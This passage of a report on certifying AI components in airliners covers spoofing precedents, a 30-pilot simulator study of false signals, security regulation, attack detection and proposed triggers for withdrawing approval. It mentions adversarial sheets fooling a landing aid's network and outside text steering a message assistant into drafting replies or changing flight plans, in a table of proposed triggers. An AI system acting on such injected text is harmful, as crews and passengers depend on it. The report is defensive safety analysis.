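A manufacturer could argue that authorities already accept airliners that an outsider can mislead by radio, so they should also accept airliners that an outsider can mislead with a printed sheet.

Engineers designed all three radio systems before cheap software-defined radios existed, so the authorities that first approved the systems did not knowingly accept today's threat. Smith and colleagues estimate that a good attacker's equipment costs under $15,000 and a basic set under $3,000.

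Authorities still approve new airliners with satellite receivers and TCAS, even though researchers published attacks on both years ago and the authorities know about the weaknesses. Withdrawing this equipment would cause immediate harm, because TCAS prevents collisions and has to work with the equipment on every other aircraft, and much of the world's airspace now depends on satellite navigation. Rejecting a landing aid that no airline has used yet, by contrast, would not remove any existing protection.

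The weaknesses also differ in that engineers know in principle how to authenticate a radio message, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent for a runway image. Authentication would stop most radio forgeries, though not delayed rebroadcasts of genuine signals. The main obstacle to adopting it has been the cost of changing equipment worldwide.

The precedent suggests that a known weakness does not automatically make an aircraft unsafe if the crew and the other equipment can detect a false answer and continue without it. This supports approving the contained landing aid, but not a component that is the only source of its information. Authorities tolerate satellite spoofing partly because they can no longer do without satellites, and they could end up tolerating an AI component's weakness for the same reason if airlines come to depend on it.

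### Thirty pilots under attack

Procedures for false signals rely heavily on the crew. Smith and colleagues studied how crews respond by having 30 pilots, all currently or recently qualified on the Airbus A320, fly a simulator while false signals affected their instruments. After a practice flight, each pilot made three flights of about 30 minutes, each with a different attack. The pilots knew that the study concerned cyberattacks, but not which systems would be affected or when.

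In the terrain attack, a "pull up" alarm sounded about 500 feet above the ground on a normal approach. In the traffic attack, up to ten false aircraft appeared to fly towards the pilot's own. In the landing attack, a false glide path led to a point 2.05 km too far along the runway and put the aircraft 107 m too high.

| Attack | Immediate response | Later response | Pilots who felt less safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
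| False terrain alarm | 20 of 30 abandoned the first approach | 12 switched the warning system off | 14 |
| False traffic | 29 of 30 obeyed the instructions while they were switched on | 26 turned the system down or off, 11 of them completely off | 28 |
| False glide path | 26 of 30 abandoned the first approach | 25 of those 26 would not trust the glide path again | 19 |

Nobody had a major incident. The traffic attack was the most disruptive, and pilots obeyed an average of 4.5 false instructions before they turned the system down. Two flew back to their departure airport. In the false glide path attack, the pilots who abandoned the approach did so at an average height of 930 feet, a little over a minute before touchdown. Many had noticed nothing wrong until they saw the lights beside the runway that show whether an aircraft is too high or too low.

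Each pilot flew alone on a desktop simulator with general-purpose controls, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by this. A second pilot would probably have helped. But the weather was good and the pilots were expecting an attack of some kind, so a surprised crew in fog might do worse. Almost all the pilots said they would respond the same way in a real aircraft.

### What this means for a human fallback

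The results on pilots' skill are encouraging, but they don't justify giving a pilot the same credit as a level A fallback. If 30 pilots face an attack and none has an accident, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below 9.5%. A larger study could lower that figure, but not close to one in a billion.

Pilots in the glide path attack could catch the false position because they had a trustworthy cue, the runway lights, and about a minute to use it. If a landing aid guides an aircraft through cloud down to 60 m, and the aircraft is descending at 3.5 m/s, the pilot first sees the runway 17 seconds from the ground. That may be enough time for a routine go-around, but not to work out which instrument is wrong. The monitor should therefore start the go-around automatically, with the pilot as an additional protection.

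Automatic action also avoids the problem of pilots disregarding alarms. Ten of the 30 pilots landed with the terrain alarm sounding, most because they had correctly recognised it as false. An attacker who triggered the landing aid's monitor every evening would teach crews to distrust it, and some would want to switch it off. The designer can make switching off the monitor also switch off the aid, so that crews cannot use the network without the monitor.

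The alternative a crew chooses also matters. After abandoning the false glide path, nine pilots switched to a satellite navigation approach, and eight kept using the direction beam of the same landing system. Both choices worked because the attacker had falsified only the glide path. Before an authority gives credit for switching to another source, the manufacturer should show that the same attacker could not easily falsify that source too.

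For the message assistant, the study is less encouraging, because a false summary sounds no alarm and no lights beside the runway contradict it.

Of the 30 pilots, 28 thought simulator training for cyberattacks would be valuable, though some warned it could teach crews to ignore genuine alarms. An authority that relies on the crew should require such training and test whether it works.

### Security duties after approval

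An approval applies to an aircraft kept in its approved condition. The main industry guidance on security is ED-204A, or DO-355A in America. Its topics include how airlines load software, control access to the aircraft's network ports, manage digital certificates and handle security incidents. The landing aid's file of learned parameters should come under the same controls as other airborne software.

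In Europe, two regulations known together as Part-IS now make information security a legal duty for most aviation organisations. According to EASA, the one covering companies that design and build aircraft, among others, took effect on 16 October 2025, and the one covering airlines, maintenance companies and the authorities themselves took effect on 22 February 2026. Each organisation must assess its risks, treat the unacceptable ones, detect security events and report serious ones to its authority, normally within 72 hours.

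Under EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025), the guidance for design and production organisations, a company that cannot treat a risk on schedule should record the delay and the reason. A responsible manager must accept it, which in a design organisation means the head of design or a delegate. That person can make acceptance depend on *compensating controls*, other measures that reduce or detect the risk in the meantime. If the risk could lead to an unsafe condition, the company should also inform the authority.

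This comes close to a procedure for tolerating a weakness that cannot be removed, with a named person, conditions and notice to the authority. But it assumes that the treatment is only delayed. For such a weakness, a company could keep renewing the delay until renewal became a formality. It would be more honest to treat the monitor and fallback as the permanent treatment, and to set a date to review the finding that the network itself cannot be fixed.

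### Finding out about attacks

Airlines can report an attack only if they recognise one. A false runway position may look like an ordinary error by the network, and the sheet that caused it may be gone by morning. The aircraft should therefore store the camera images and position data from every handover.

EASA's advice on reporting satellite interference is a useful model. Airlines need not report jamming to the authority if it had no effect on safety, because there are so many cases and analysts learn little from them. They should report every case of spoofing, because those cases still reveal new effects and EASA needs them to judge the safety of each aircraft type. Under a similar rule for the landing aid, airlines would report every handover they cannot explain and merely count those with a known harmless cause, such as a dirty lens.

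Comparing aircraft would reveal more than any single report. EASA looks for spoofing in the positions that aircraft broadcast, and flags any that would require a physically impossible speed. A manufacturer could look for handovers that cluster at one runway. Suppose ordinary errors cause a handover on one landing in 10,000, and a runway has 100 landings a day. The expected number is 0.01 a day, and the chance of two or more on the same day is about

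0.01² / 2 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000. Across 1,000 such runways, chance alone would produce a pair about once every 20 days. Two handovers at one runway in a day are therefore good evidence of a local cause, and checking them would not take much work. The cause might turn out to be fresh paint or snow, but somebody should go and look.

### After an update or a new attack

ICAO's reasons for repeating a risk assessment include new threats, new knowledge, new requirements and changes to the function. When one of these arises for an AI component, it helps to identify which part of the safety argument it affects.

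If a researcher publishes a better way to fool the landing aid's network, the approval should stand, because it already assumes that attackers can fool the network. The manufacturer would still need to check whether attackers can now force go-arounds more often than crews and traffic controllers can manage. If a researcher finds a way to make the camera and the radio report the same false position, one of the argument's premises no longer holds, even if nobody has used the method against an aircraft. An authority that waited for an incident before acting would repeat the mistake in ICAO's formula.

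Updates need a similar distinction. Retraining the network leaves most of the safety case intact, but using its output for a new purpose means the case must be reviewed again. Each version should have its own approval record, and the airline should keep the previous version in case it needs to revert to it.

### Proposed triggers for limiting or withdrawing approval

No authority has published triggers for this kind of component, so the following are proposals, and their numbers would need adjusting in service. The authority and the manufacturer should agree on them before the first flight, because once a fleet is in service both will have a reason to defend it.

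| Event | Proposed response |
| --- | --- |
| One unexplained handover | Aid off for the rest of that approach; airline sends in the recording |
| Two handovers at one runway within a day | Aid off at that runway for every airline until somebody has inspected the ground |
| Spoofing reported in a region where the monitor relies on satellite navigation | Aid off in that region |
| Any handover slower than the safety case assumes | Higher handover limit within a week, or aid off |
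| An airport closes the radio aid that the monitor uses | No use of the aid at that airport |
| An undeclared change to the network or its connections | Approval suspended for that version |
| A false position passes the monitor, in service or in a credible test | Aid off across the fleet the same day |
| The manufacturer stops analysing reports | Approval ends on a date set in advance |
| Outside text makes the message assistant draft a reply or change a flight plan | Assistant off across the fleet the same day |
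| A manipulated summary hides a safety-critical notice | Summaries off; original messages only |

The quick responses must be agreed in advance because attackers can act faster than regulators. An authority can order airlines to disable equipment through an airworthiness directive, but drafting one takes time. If the authority specifies in the approval when airlines should switch the aid off, they can act on the first evening and the directive can follow.

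Same-day withdrawal also has to be possible in practice. If hundreds of flights cannot land without the aid, the authority will be under great pressure to keep it running, as it would be if it tried to switch off satellite navigation. Airlines could show they are ready by flying one day a year with the aid switched off everywhere. If an airline cannot do this without cancelling flights, the authority should restrict the aid before an attack makes withdrawal necessary.

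A manufacturer should be able to regain a withdrawn approval, but only after explaining how the attack succeeded, changing the part that failed and letting an independent team attack the changed system. Retraining the network on images of the last attack would not be enough, because the next attacker will use a different one.

### Refusal

An authority that has to assume a successful attack should refuse approval if the component's worst output could be catastrophic and no independent check can detect it, if the only protection is a pilot with a few seconds to notice, or if the airline's plans leave no safe way to fly without the component. It should also refuse if the manufacturer will not name someone to take responsibility for the remaining risk.

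If an authority rejects a landing aid because it fears an attack, and the attack never happens, people may still die in ordinary accidents that the aid would have prevented. Authorities therefore have a strong reason to look for a narrower use before refusing altogether. The aid could be used only down to 60 m, or it could only warn the pilot when its position estimate disagrees with the other instruments. The message assistant could highlight urgent notices without summarising them.

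Some applications cannot be narrowed and remain useful, such as guiding an aircraft to touchdown in fog at a remote airstrip when nothing else on board can check the landing aid. The authority should refuse that use until the manufacturer adds a second, independent way to locate the runway. Meanwhile, airlines can serve the airstrip when pilots can see the runway.
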